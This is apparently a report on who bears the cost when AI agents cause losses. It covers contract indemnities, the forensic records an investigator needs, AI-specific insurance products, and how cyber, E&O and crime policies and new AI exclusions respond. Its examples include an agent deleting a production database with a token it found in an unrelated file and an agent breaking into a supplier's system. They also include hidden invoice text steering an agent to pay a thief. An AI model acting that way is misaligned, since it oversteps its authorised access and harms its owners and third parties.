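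An *indemnity* is a promise to cover somebody else's loss or legal claim. Under its commercial terms in 2025, Anthropic agreed to defend paying customers against claims that their authorised use of Claude or its output infringed patents, copyrights, trademarks or trade secrets. The indemnity didn't cover a payment sent to the wrong account. With some exceptions, the terms also capped each side's liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and excluded liability for lost profits and lost data. OpenAI's business terms had a similar 12-month cap. Providers revise these terms, so those in a buyer's own contract may differ.

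Suppose the wholesaler pays an agent vendor $12,000 a year under a contract that caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees, and a court orders the wholesaler to pay $300,000 for harm that the vendor's software caused. The wholesaler can recover at most $12,000 from the vendor and has to find the other $288,000 elsewhere. It probably has no contract with the model provider. If the model was at fault, the vendor may be able to recover the $12,000 from the provider, but that wouldn't increase the amount the wholesaler recovers.

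A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it, so the people who suffered the $300,000 loss could sue the vendor directly for the full amount if they could prove negligence. Vendors therefore need liability insurance even when their contracts with customers strongly favour them. Some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the vendor, and liability policies often exclude liability that the policyholder took on only by making such a promise.

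Data protection law limits the effect of these contracts. Under the GDPR, the wholesaler would normally be the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the vendor would be a *processor*, which handles it on the wholesaler's instructions. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or departed from those instructions. If both are responsible for the same harm, the injured person can claim full compensation from either, and the two companies then divide the cost.

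Users can also sue a vendor over what its product collects. IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits* describes a proposed US class action filed on 27 November 2026. The plaintiffs allege that after they switched off access to their browsing history, Comet kept sending Perplexity the addresses of pages they visited. They want $5,000 per violation under California privacy law. The court hasn't ruled on the allegations.

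### Which records show the cause?

The division of liability often depends on why the agent acted. In a civil case, the claimant generally has to show that its account is more likely than not. The bank's log alone can't settle this, so an investigator needs other records:

| Possible cause | Records that would support it | Who may be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The text the model read was correct and complete, but the call it proposed was wrong | The deployer, and possibly the vendor or model provider |
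| Bad configuration | The policy rules, token scopes or software version in force at the time let through something they should have stopped | Whoever set them up |
| Prompt injection | The original document, a tool description or the agent's memory contained planted instructions | The attacker, and anyone who was careless about the risk |
| A user's instruction | A message from a logged-in user requested the action | The user, and usually the user's employer |

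These causes can overlap. If hidden text in an invoice caused the agent to change a supplier's bank details, the investigator would find both a prompt injection and a configuration that allowed the change.

The agent's own explanation cannot replace these records, as the PocketOS case showed. Li says the thin audit trail made it difficult to reconstruct exactly what OpenClaw had done and why, even in widely reported incidents.

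A company can lose a case by failing to produce records it should have kept. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't produce them, so that defence failed. It also gave no evidence of the correct bereavement fare. The tribunal inferred that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted a figure of C$380 that Moffatt remembered from a phone call. An owner that can't produce its agent's logs risks the same inference.

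### Why a replay may give a different answer

An investigator can give the model the same text again and see whether it proposes the same call. It may not, even if the records are accurate. A model usually chooses each piece of its output at random from several likely candidates. Turning this randomness off doesn't guarantee identical output, because small rounding differences in the provider's computers can change which of two nearly equal candidates is chosen. The provider may also have replaced the model, and a web page or mailbox that the agent read may have changed.

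Rare errors are especially hard to reproduce. If the model misreads a particular invoice once in 1,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that 100 replays will show no error (0.999^100). A clean set of replays would therefore be weak evidence that the model had not made the mistake.

Repeated replays are more useful for comparing causes. Suppose an investigator runs the disputed step 100 times with the hidden text and 100 times without it, and the agent proposes the payment to the thief in 60 runs and 2 runs respectively. If the hidden text never prevents a payment that would otherwise happen, the share of payments it caused is

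(60 − 2) / 60 ≈ 97%.

This strongly supports injection as the cause. If the agent had also made the payment in 40 of the runs without the text, the share would be 33%, which is below the "more likely than not" standard. Both calculations depend on how accurate the replay is, so the investigator needs the model version, instructions and tool results from the day of the payment.

### Investigating a disputed payment

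The owner has to stop the agent without destroying the evidence, and can do so by revoking its credentials. Deleting the agent or resetting its memory may erase the text that explains the payment. Some records may exist only on the vendor's or model provider's servers, where routine deletion can remove them within weeks, so the owner should immediately ask both companies to preserve them.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers approve panels of AI specialists before any incident, and that they encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. Such a report would help insurers learn from losses, but it can also help the other side in a lawsuit. In 2020, a US court ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on the bank's data breach to customers who were suing it. A policyholder should therefore involve its lawyers before commissioning a report.

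For a disputed payment of $8,400 to supplier 114, in which the money went to a thief's account, the wholesaler should keep:

- **The original email and invoice file**, because the extracted text may not show that some of the words were white on white.
- **The full text the model read**, both in the run that made the payment and in any earlier run that changed the supplier's record.
- **Each proposed call and the request the harness actually sent**, since a software fault could have altered the amount or account between them.
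- **The policy rules, token scopes, and model and software versions** in force at the time.
- **The identity and instructions of whoever started each run**, with any approval and what the approver saw on the screen.
- **The history of changes to the supplier's record**, and the bank's confirmation of the payment.

The change history is the best place to start. If it shows a new account number a week before the payment, the investigator can find the run that made the change and read the invoice the agent was processing. If the account number never changed, the investigator should compare the proposed call with the request that reached the bank.

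## What do policies written for AI agents cover?

The wholesaler needs a policy that covers both the reason its agent sent money to a thief and the kind of loss that resulted. Insurers have launched more than a dozen products for AI risks, most of them since 2024. They advertise these in press releases and on product pages, but Leung and colleagues point out that the policy wording is generally not public. The terms below are therefore the advertised ones, and a signed policy could cover less.

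### Cowbell's "AI Incident"

On 1 January 2027, Cowbell, a US cyber insurance company, will start selling a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), an "AI Incident" triggers the policy. This happens when an AI tool "acts without required approval", exceeds its authorised scope, discloses data it shouldn't, produces inaccurate or unsafe outputs, fails to stay within set controls or is manipulated by an attacker.

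This trigger depends on what the agent was authorised to do rather than what its permissions allowed. When the payments agent sent $60,000 to an account number from an email, its token was valid but a required approval was missing, and the missing approval matters more here. The wholesaler would still have to prove that it required approval, which is much easier if it wrote the rule down before the loss.

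The loss also has to be of a kind the policy covers. Cowbell lists five kinds of cost to the policyholder itself, though the list is not exhaustive:

- **Incident response:** investigating and containing the incident, isolating the AI tool and preserving evidence.
- **Output correction:** correcting or withdrawing a wrong or unsafe output and notifying the people who received it.
- **Direct transaction loss:** money the business can't recover after manipulation, an unapproved action or a control failure.
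- **Runaway cost:** unauthorised usage charges, for instance from an agent stuck in a loop.
- **LLMjacking:** usage charges run up by someone with stolen credentials.

Simple mistakes may still not be covered. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a scenario from Cowbell in which a payments agent misreads approval statuses and pays for cancelled orders without human sign-off, and a supplier goes into liquidation before returning the money. In the earlier case, by contrast, the agent misread a decimal point and overpaid an honest supplier by $75,600, and the wholesaler had no approval rule. That misreading is probably an inaccurate output, and so an AI Incident. But the $75,600 may not count as a direct transaction loss, because nobody manipulated the agent, no required approval was missing, and arguably no control failed. If the wholesaler had required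 approval above $10,000 and the agent had ignored the rule, the same error would fit the description much better.

Cover for data incidents is also uncertain. When the agent emailed 4,000 customers' details to the wrong hotel, the wholesaler spent $30,000 on an investigation and $12,000 on notices. The investigation fits the first item on Cowbell's list. The notices may not fit any, because the second item refers to people who received a faulty output, not people whose data leaked. If an agent deletes a database, Cowbell says it will address the cost of restoring operations, but none of the five items expressly covers rebuilding data or lost income.

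The liability side may cover claims of algorithmic discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage, as well as regulatory proceedings and some fines. This list doesn't include purely financial losses, such as the $300,000 that the 15 firms spent checking their systems after installing the wholesaler's faulty program. However, another of Cowbell's scenarios involves such a loss. A bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns with outdated rates, and the clients face penalties and sue. How far a policy covers financial claims depends on its wording.

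Neither article gives a limit, a retention or any exclusions. Bacudo reports that Cowbell will sell the policy on a *non-admitted* basis, which means the insurer behind it isn't licensed in the buyer's state but can legally sell there through specialist brokers. If a non-admitted insurer fails, the state's guarantee fund usually doesn't pay its claims.

### Liability policies from Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and HSB

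Armilla is a managing general agent, which designs and sells policies while insurers carry the risk. It launched its AI liability policy in April 2025 with underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. Armilla (2025) says the policy is triggered when an AI system underperforms, for example by failing to work as intended or making critical errors that lead to damages. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the policy was for US businesses but applied worldwide.

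In January 2026, Armilla (2026) raised its maximum limit to $25 million per organisation and expanded its cover for agents. The policy now includes claims arising from "incorrect decisions, improper tool use, or escalation errors". It also covers claims over data that an AI system discloses without a break-in, and over damage to other people's property.

Every item Armilla lists for this "all-risks" policy is either a third party's claim or a regulatory matter. If the agent sends the wholesaler's own $60,000 to the wrong firm, none of the listed items would cover the loss. The policy would be more useful to the company that sold the agent, because if the wholesaler sued that vendor for the $60,000, the claim would be for a third party's financial loss from a model error, which Armilla lists.

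Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla avoids covering medical diagnostics and mental health applications, and tests a customer's models before agreeing to cover them. The article also reports that Founder Shield, an insurance broker, offers professional services policies that cover AI malfunctions. Clients can pay to extend these policies to their own losses, such as those caused by an AI system ordering too much stock.

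AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, combines insurance with an audit against that standard. When AIUC launched, Fortune (2025) reported that the insurance would cover both vendors and their customers if an agent caused harm. Fortune's examples were a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data and a finance assistant that misquotes tax information. Leung and colleagues list the AIUC product with a $50 million limit.

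At least one such policy is in force. In February 2026, AIUC announced in *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software, was the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1. The policy covers agents that ElevenLabs' customers use, for instance if an agent gives a caller incorrect information. Employers insure theft by staff and negligence by staff under different policies, so the announcement's description of these agents as insurable "just like any other employee" is too simple. According to Newsmax, a commercial property firm tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and had to buy a special policy instead.

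Less is public about two other products. Leung and colleagues report that Testudo, another managing general agent with backing from Lloyd's, began underwriting liability cover for mid-sized companies in January 2026. Its public materials mention prompt injection and tool misuse. HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, launched AI liability insurance for small businesses in March. The researchers checked 55 threats and found that HSB expressly offered cover for only one, intellectual property infringement. HSB may still cover an agent's mistakes, but a buyer couldn't assume so from the product's name. The study gives no limit or exclusions for either product.

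Policy limits range from $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Trout and colleagues argue that limits could reach billions of dollars by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

### How a performance guarantee differs

Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, backs a vendor's guarantee to its customers that an AI system will perform to an agreed standard. Unlike a liability policy, it pays based on measured performance, so a customer doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless. The premium rises with the volume of use, and each guarantee has its own limit.

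In a hypothetical example, a vendor guarantees that at least 99.9% of a wholesaler's 10,000 yearly payments will be correct, and promises to pay $20,000 if fewer are.

- **First year.** The agent makes four wrong payments, including $60,000 to a firm that goes bankrupt before returning it. Since 99.96% of payments were correct, the guarantee pays nothing.
- **Second year.** The agent makes 30 wrong payments, and the recipients return all the money. Only 99.7% of payments were correct, so the guarantee pays $20,000, although the wholesaler lost very little.

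A vendor's liability insurance could pay in the first year, but only if the vendor was legally responsible for the $60,000. If the contract capped the vendor's liability to the wholesaler at $12,000, the vendor's insurer would owe no more than that. In the second year, the wholesaler would have almost nothing to claim.

A guarantee thus suits frequent, measurable errors, such as those caused by *model drift*, the gradual loss of accuracy when the data a model receives changes. It offers little protection against a single disastrous action. Leung and colleagues found that Munich Re's public materials covered 12 of the threats they examined, including drift, false outputs and prompt injection, but not tool misuse or rogue agents.

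### AI cover inside cyber policies

Some insurers have added AI to their cyber policies through an *endorsement*, an amendment to a policy's terms. An endorsement often leaves the main policy's trigger, limit and exclusions in place, so an agent's error may still have to qualify as a cyber incident to be covered.

AXA XL introduced an endorsement for generative AI in October 2024. Leung and colleagues coded it as expressly covering poisoned data, disclosure of sensitive information, infringement and breaches of regulation, but not tool misuse. Coalition's broader AI endorsement, part of its basic cyber policy since 2025, covers 41 of the 55 threats. These include tool misuse and the hijacking of an agent's goal, but the researchers rate the endorsement as silent on indirect prompt injection. Hiding instructions in an invoice may be both goal hijacking and indirect prompt injection, so whether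 Coalition pays could depend on how the incident is classified. Coalition's separate deepfake endorsement pays for the response to a fake video, but cover for money sent to the fraudster depends on the crime wording.

Cowbell has advertised the AI cover in its existing cyber product, Prime One, in two very different ways. In Cowbell's *The Sound Approach to AI Risk Insurance*, its chief executive gives an agent "accidentally wiping a database" as an example of the shocks the policy absorbs. The launch announcement, Cowbell (2026), describes cover for AI incidents that includes "unauthorized use or access to AI systems". The PocketOS deletion fits the first description well but the second badly, because PocketOS's own staff were using the agent. The wholesaler probably couldn't buy Prime One, as the US version is for organisations with annual revenue between $250 million and $1 billion. Its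 limit is $10 million.

Corgi, a start-up insurer, offers AI modules that technology companies can add to their E&O policies. PYMNTS lists Corgi among the sellers of standalone AI policies, but Corgi (2026) says the product isn't standalone. The difference matters to a buyer worried about its own financial losses, because E&O insurance doesn't normally cover them.

A business with separate cyber and AI policies can end up with two insurers that each say the other should pay for a loss. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) try to prevent this with Vanguard AI, which combines Chaucer's cyber and technology E&O cover with Armilla's AI liability policy. Chaucer's part pays first for break-ins, outages and failures of technology services. Armilla's part covers faulty outputs and agents' actions when no cyber event has occurred. If a loss involves both, rules agreed in advance divide it according to the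 harm. The announcement doesn't include these rules, which would decide how to divide a loss when hidden text made an agent's own error worse. The AI limit of $25 million or more is separate from the cyber limit of $10 million, so claims under one don't use up the other.

### The four classes of failure compared

The table sorts the eight products' cover by the classes used throughout this report. "Advertised" means that public materials name the risk or use terms broad enough to include it. No entry is marked "policy wording", because none is based on the text of a policy. The entries for Testudo, HSB, aiSure, AXA XL and Coalition rely on Leung and colleagues' coding, as do the entries for manipulated actions under Armilla and AIUC.

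| Product | Erroneous action | Data misuse | Manipulated action | Out-of-scope action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowbell AI Liability | Advertised, for own losses and liability | Advertised, mainly for response costs | Advertised, including stolen funds | Advertised as a trigger; strangers' financial losses not stated |
| Armilla | Advertised, liability only | Advertised, liability only | Advertised, liability only | Not stated |
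| AIUC | Advertised, for liability | Advertised, for liability | Advertised, for liability | Not stated |
| Testudo | Advertised, for liability | Advertised, for liability | Advertised, for liability | Not stated |
| HSB | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Munich Re aiSure | Advertised, if performance falls below the guarantee | Advertised, on the same condition | Advertised, on the same condition | Not stated |
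| AXA XL endorsement | Not stated | Advertised | Advertised for poisoned data | Not stated |
| Coalition endorsement | Advertised | Advertised | Advertised for goal hijacking | Not stated |

The last column is the weakest. Leung and colleagues rate Armilla, AIUC, Testudo and Coalition as covering "rogue agents", but that OWASP label can apply to all four classes, so the rating doesn't establish that an insurer would pay if the wholesaler's agent broke into a supplier's computer. The incidents at Hugging Face and elsewhere became public only from July 2026, after most of these products were on sale.

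The first column matters most to a firm worried about losing its own money. Of the eight policies, only Cowbell's was announced with an express offer to replace funds that an agent paid out without approval.

### What Leung and colleagues counted

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, as they stood in May 2026. That makes 1,430 combinations. In 969 of them, the researchers found no public position or the threat was irrelevant to the product. The other 461 divide as follows:

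| Position | Combinations | Share of the 461 |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |

The 52.7% is an upper bound because of what Leung and colleagues call the "marketing grade naming rule". If an insurer's public description named a risk, they coded it as affirmative, even though only the policy wording could confirm the cover. A product page that mentions "hallucination" therefore counts in full, whatever exclusions or sublimits the policy contains. Under a second rule, they coded a threat as affirmative if a general phrase such as "AI Agent Failure" plausibly included it. They expect the share would be substantially lower if they required evidence from policy wording.

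The figure also gives a start-up's policy the same weight as a global insurer's, and a rare threat the same weight as a common one, so it doesn't measure the share of AI losses that insurers would cover or the share of businesses with cover. Three products, from AIUC, Coalition and Armilla, account for 115 of the 243 affirmative combinations, or 47%. The choice of products also affects the figure, since 14 of the 26 are AI products and endorsements that the researchers included because insurers market them as such.

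In May, most AI insurance products didn't specifically address attacks that run up a victim's computing bill. Cowbell has since introduced a policy that does, under "LLMjacking", and it also covers some charges that an agent runs up by itself.

### Has an insurer paid for an agent's action?

Neither these announcements nor Leung and colleagues confirm that an insurer has paid a claim for an agent's action. Cowbell's scenarios are hypothetical, and nobody can claim on its new policy yet. ElevenLabs' policy shows that insurers have sold cover, but not how they handle a claim. The closest evidence comes from the LLMjacking claims that At-Bay received, but those arose from stolen keys, and At-Bay may not have paid them.

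The lack of confirmed payments doesn't show that insurers refuse to pay. Leung and colleagues note that Armilla and AIUC had each sold affirmative cover for less than two policy years. Liability claims often take longer than that to settle, and many settlements are confidential. Munich Re has sold aiSure for much longer but doesn't publish its losses on it.

Without loss data, it is hard to tell whether insurers are covering the right risks. In a companion study, *Coverage Without Casualties?*, Leung and colleagues compared their threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. The comparison probably understates drift, because a gradual loss of accuracy rarely makes the news. Still, it shows that the number of threats a policy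 covers is a poor guide to how useful it will be.

PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some people in the industry regard warnings about uninsured AI risk as overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Published claims would help to settle that argument. Before signing, a buyer can describe its own likely losses to the insurer. The wholesaler could ask whether the policy would repay the $75,600 lost to a misread decimal point if no approval rule existed. If the answer is yes, it should ask the insurer to put that in an endorsement, because a salesperson's emailed assurance may not bind the insurer.

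## When do older business policies respond?

A business without a policy for AI agents may still be covered by its older policies, because most of them don't mention AI. In a US coverage dispute, however, the policyholder generally has to show that the loss fits the policy's trigger before the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. So the lack of an AI exclusion doesn't help if the agent's action doesn't fit the trigger.

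The clauses quoted here come from real policies and specimen forms. Courts have given almost no guidance on how they would apply to an AI agent, so the applications described here are inferences.

### Cyber policies and the missing intruder

A security event usually triggers cyber cover. A sample Chubb policy for small businesses begins its definition of "Cyber Incident" with an actual or reasonably suspected "Network Security Failure". CFC's *Cyber Proactive Response* (2025) pays legal costs that are "a direct result of a cyber event". Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* pointed out in August 2026 that an agent can cause a loss without any such event, by using access its owner deliberately gave it. Whether older policies respond differs for three kinds of loss.

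The first is a deletion with valid credentials, such as the one at PocketOS. Beazley, a British insurer, covers data deletion under its Breach Response policy, but only if the deletion directly results from "a failure of Computer Security to prevent a Security Breach". PocketOS could argue that its agent had no right to use a token it found in an unrelated file. An insurer could reply that PocketOS's own staff were running the agent and that the token was genuine. The insurer probably has the better argument, unless the policy defines a breach to include unauthorised use by an insider.

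Lost income may be easier to claim. Beazley's *Policy wording and guidance* covers business interruption that results from a security breach or a "system failure". Cyber policies often define a system failure as an unplanned outage, which can happen without an intruder. PocketOS would still have to show that a database on Railway's servers counted as its own system. The insurer might also argue that nothing failed, because Railway's software carried out a valid request. Policies often list the cost of rebuilding records separately from lost income, as Chubb's sample does with "Digital Data Recovery Costs" and "Business Interruption Loss", so a policyholder may have to satisfy two triggers to recover both.

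The second loss, an injected data theft, fits a cyber policy best of the three. Hidden instructions in an email make an assistant send its owner's files to a thief. Privacy cover often depends on whether someone received data he had no right to see, as the thief did, so it can apply even if the insurer argues that nobody broke in because the email arrived normally and the assistant used its own access. The Beazley policy lists theft, loss and unauthorised disclosure separately from the incidents that require a security failure. In a 2026 cyber endorsement from the Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund, which insures lawyers, the definition of a breach-notice law refers to access by an "unauthorized person". A thief fits that description even if the assistant does not.

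In the third case, the policyholder's agent enters someone else's system. If the wholesaler's payments agent logs in to a supplier's accounts system, the supplier has suffered an ordinary intrusion. The supplier's own cyber policy may well respond, and its insurer may then try to recover the money from the wholesaler. The wholesaler's policy is poorly suited to this claim because nobody breached the wholesaler's security. Beazley's clause covers malicious code that passes from the policyholder's systems to somebody else's, but only if the policyholder's security failed first. That condition would be met if a hacker had taken over the agent, but probably not if the agent broke in unprompted.

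Some insurers have widened the events that trigger cover. In March 2024, Coalition (2024) added an "AI security event", in which AI caused a failure of computer systems' security, to its definition of a security failure or data breach. This establishes that an AI can be the cause, but it doesn't clearly help PocketOS, because no security failed in its case.

### Errors and omissions: did a client suffer?

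Beazley's 2016 specimen policy for technology errors and omissions (E&O) covers damages that the policyholder owes because of "any negligent act, error or omission, or any unintentional breach of contract". The mistake must result in a technology product failing to perform its function, and someone must make a claim against the policyholder.

PocketOS's case fits this clause much better than the cyber clause. If the car rental firms that lost access to their bookings had sued, PocketOS could have described the deletion as an error that made its product fail, and it wouldn't have mattered that the token was valid. The insurer might question whether the agent's error was an error "by the Insured", but the law generally attributes an agent's actions to its owner. The policy still wouldn't cover PocketOS's own losses.

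The wholesaler has no E&O claim for its $75,600 overpayment, because no client was involved. A bookkeeping firm that made the same mistake with a client's money would have a plausible claim. The company that sold the agent would also have one if the wholesaler sued it.

### Crime policies: who was deceived?

Many crime policies cover *social engineering fraud*, in which a criminal deceives an employee into sending money. These policies commonly define an employee as a natural person, which an AI agent is not. If hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay a thief without any staff involvement, the wholesaler may be unable to show that an employee was deceived.

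A separate clause for computer fraud could be more useful. Two appeals court decisions, neither involving AI, show how differently judges can read such clauses:

- In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), fraudsters used a phone call and an email to get an oil company to change a supplier's bank details. Its policy covered loss "resulting directly from the use of any computer to fraudulently cause a transfer". The Fifth Circuit rejected the claim because the email was merely incidental to a payment that staff had authorised.
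- In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), staff wired about $4.8 million after receiving emails that appeared to come from the company's president. The policy covered the fraudulent entry of data into a computer system. The Second Circuit found that the loss was covered, although employees had sent the money themselves.

Using an agent may strengthen a computer fraud claim. In *Apache*, people made phone calls and approved invoices between the email and the payment. If an agent reads the hidden text and pays, no person acts in between, and the thief has fairly literally used the wholesaler's computer to cause the transfer. However, replacing the clerk with software could weaken a social engineering claim.

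The insurer can still argue that the wholesaler authorised the payment by giving the agent a token. Many crime policies exclude property that the policyholder parts with voluntarily, even if it was tricked. In a leaflet for brokers, Chubb suggests asking whether an "authorised instruction" exclusion could defeat a claim. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, expects a similar dispute about whether a transfer was voluntary in cases like Arup's. Arup, an engineering firm, lost about $25 million after a deepfake video call deceived an employee.

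### Do the triggers leave a gap?

Two law firms emphasise the cover that existing policies can already provide. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) argues that privacy losses may trigger cyber, technology E&O or general liability policies, and that cyber or property insurance may respond when AI logistics software fails and interrupts a supply chain. Fenwick notes that cyber policies could historically respond to data breaches involving AI, and technology E&O policies to liability for software errors.

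Morgan Lewis' *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026) gives a contrary example. A company lets an agent into its network to repair security weaknesses, but the agent exploits one, moves through connected systems and exposes sensitive data. There may be no hacker and no unauthorised access at the start, which could determine whether the loss meets the policy's definitions. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) draws the same conclusion from PocketOS.

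These positions concern different losses, so they conflict less than they seem to. Even Armilla's chief executive, whose company sells separate AI cover, told Reuters that some losses caused by agents "will absolutely fall within cyber policies". He said the harder cases have no conventional attacker and potentially no unauthorised use of credentials. Existing policies therefore have a reasonable chance of covering losses when someone manipulates an agent or when an agent's mistake harms a client. The clearest gap in cover is a mistake by an agent that costs only its owner money.

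Reuters reported in August that Beazley, QBE and MSIG were reviewing their cyber policies and adapting the language. What they said publicly was fairly general:

| Insurer | Position in August 2026 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Beazley | Companies want AI risks in broad cyber policies, and it is developing new coverage | Which agent actions the new coverage will include |
| QBE | Losses stay within a cyber policy if an AI event leads to a conventional cyber incident | A deletion or payment with a valid token, which may not be a conventional incident |
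| MSIG USA | Insurers will need to review policy language continually as AI learns to attack autonomously | How it would treat an agent's mistake when there is no attack |

Reuters found that most insurers were clarifying existing language in cyber policies rather than adding exclusions, though there was some discussion of targeted exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model causes losses at many organisations. Another would apply when an agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event. This second exclusion would confirm the gap in cyber cover for many erroneous actions.

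Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that no leading case had yet shown how courts would read AI exclusions. She expects the first to involve E&O or directors and officers (D&O) insurance, which covers claims against a company's managers. Disputes that settle don't set precedents. In January 2026, for example, a Chubb unit and an IT services company agreed to settle a dispute over cover for a judgment of nearly $4 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit, IT Services Firm Settle Cyber Breach Coverage Case* (2026). That case arose from a 2021 email breach at one of the IT company's clients, and the report doesn't mention AI.

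### The new exclusions

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a US insurer, had filed a much broader exclusion in late 2025.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
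| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations, which covers harm from goods sold or work finished | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley PC 51380 | D&O, E&O and fiduciary | Claims arising from almost any use or development of AI |

PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) reproduces the three ISO forms, which define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, "with the ability to create content or responses". The language model inside an agent clearly meets this definition. It is less clear how closely the AI must be connected to the loss. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, a broker's alert, warns that CG 40 47 may apply even when AI is only one contributing factor.

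The ISO forms reduce cover for incidents caused by agents less than their breadth suggests, because general liability insurance didn't normally cover misdirected payments or a policyholder's own deleted data. They would matter if the wholesaler's agent wrongly told other firms by email that a supplier was a fraudster. Defamation counts as a personal and advertising injury, so either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 could exclude the claim. If an agent running a warehouse's machinery injured someone, only CG 40 47 of the two could apply.

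Berkley's form removes cover where an AI agent's financial mistakes are most likely to lead to claims. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by Big “I”, a trade association for insurance agents, quotes the form as excluding AI use "by any person or entity". Read literally, this could defeat a bookkeeper's E&O claim over a fake invoice if the fraudster used AI to write it, even if the bookkeeper used none. According to Insurance Journal, the form also excludes a failure to identify AI-generated content from a third party. Leung and colleagues judged that it excluded 39 of their 55 threats, while the ISO forms, on a deliberately narrow reading, excluded three.

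AI exclusions vary in wording, so you can't tell from the name alone what one excludes. The law firm Haynes Boone quotes a policy that excludes claims "in any way involving" generative AI, but only if the policyholder used the AI. The firm stresses that such terms are negotiable. A second Big “I” article, *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance*, says sweeping exclusions are also appearing in crime and employment policies.

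### How many exclusions are in use?

Regulators have rarely objected. PYMNTS, citing The Information, says that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests by Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers to exclude AI from general liability policies. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* (2026) reports a lower approval rate of just over 41% for filings between January and 21 April, and a disapproval rate below 1%. Its figures come from Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings.

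The two rates probably describe different sets of filings. More than half of the filings in the second set are also unaccounted for, and many may have been awaiting a decision. If all of them were, regulators had approved about 98% of the filings they had decided. Their reasons for refusal included overly broad language and missing definitions of generative AI.

Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but doesn't add it to any policy. Insurers often file forms to keep them in reserve and apply them only to customers they consider risky. In July 2026, the Verisk executive who helped write the ISO forms didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. A co-founder of Testudo had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, but his company sells cover to businesses that lose it through these exclusions.

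About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews counted applied to umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a claim has used up the limit of the policy beneath them. A business whose main liability policy has no AI exclusion can therefore still lack cover for the part of an AI claim above that policy's limit.

### What happened with silent cyber cover

Insurers faced a similar problem in June 2017, when the destructive malware NotPetya spread through companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that had no effective cyber exclusion. Its insurers argued that the war exclusion applied because Western governments blamed the Russian military for the attack. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the remaining parties later settled.

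Lloyd's of London responded to such losses by requiring insurers to say whether they covered cyber events. Leung and colleagues report that the requirement applied to all property treaty business, a form of reinsurance, by 2020. Insurers increasingly excluded cyber losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cover for them. For a time, silent cover had favoured policyholders, who could win a large claim because the insurer had not thought to exclude the loss.

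They may not get the same opportunity with AI. Insurers began filing exclusions before any payment for an agent's action had been publicly confirmed, let alone one as large as Merck's claim. AI also raises a harder question of cause. Leung and colleagues say the question in silent cyber is usually whether a cyber event lies within some other loss, whereas AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used, the product that failed or merely part of the background. A fire started by malware is still a familiar event, but when an agent overpays a supplier, most of what happened is the AI's mistake, which may not match any familiar event in an older policy.

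Insurers and policyholders can both use the ISO exclusion forms to support their reading of older policies. PropertyCasualty360 says the standard policy was never written with generative AI in mind and that the exclusions clarify this, which favours insurers. But it also says that adding an exclusion will generally reduce coverage, so a policyholder with an older form can argue that the coverage must have existed before.

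### When two policies might pay

A loss that fits more than one policy can still leave the owner with a large bill. Suppose hidden text in invoices makes the wholesaler's agent send $400,000 to a thief. The wholesaler has two policies:

- **Crime:** a $1 million limit for computer fraud, a $100,000 sublimit for social engineering fraud, and a $25,000 retention.
- **Cyber:** a $5 million limit, a $250,000 sublimit for funds transfer fraud, and a $50,000 retention.

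Each insurer deducts its retention from the loss before it applies a sublimit. The result depends on what the insurers call the theft:

| How the insurers treat the loss | Crime pays | Cyber pays | The wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering, crime policy only | $100,000 | $0 | $300,000 |
| Computer fraud, crime policy only | $375,000 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Funds transfer fraud, cyber policy only | $0 | $250,000 | $150,000 |
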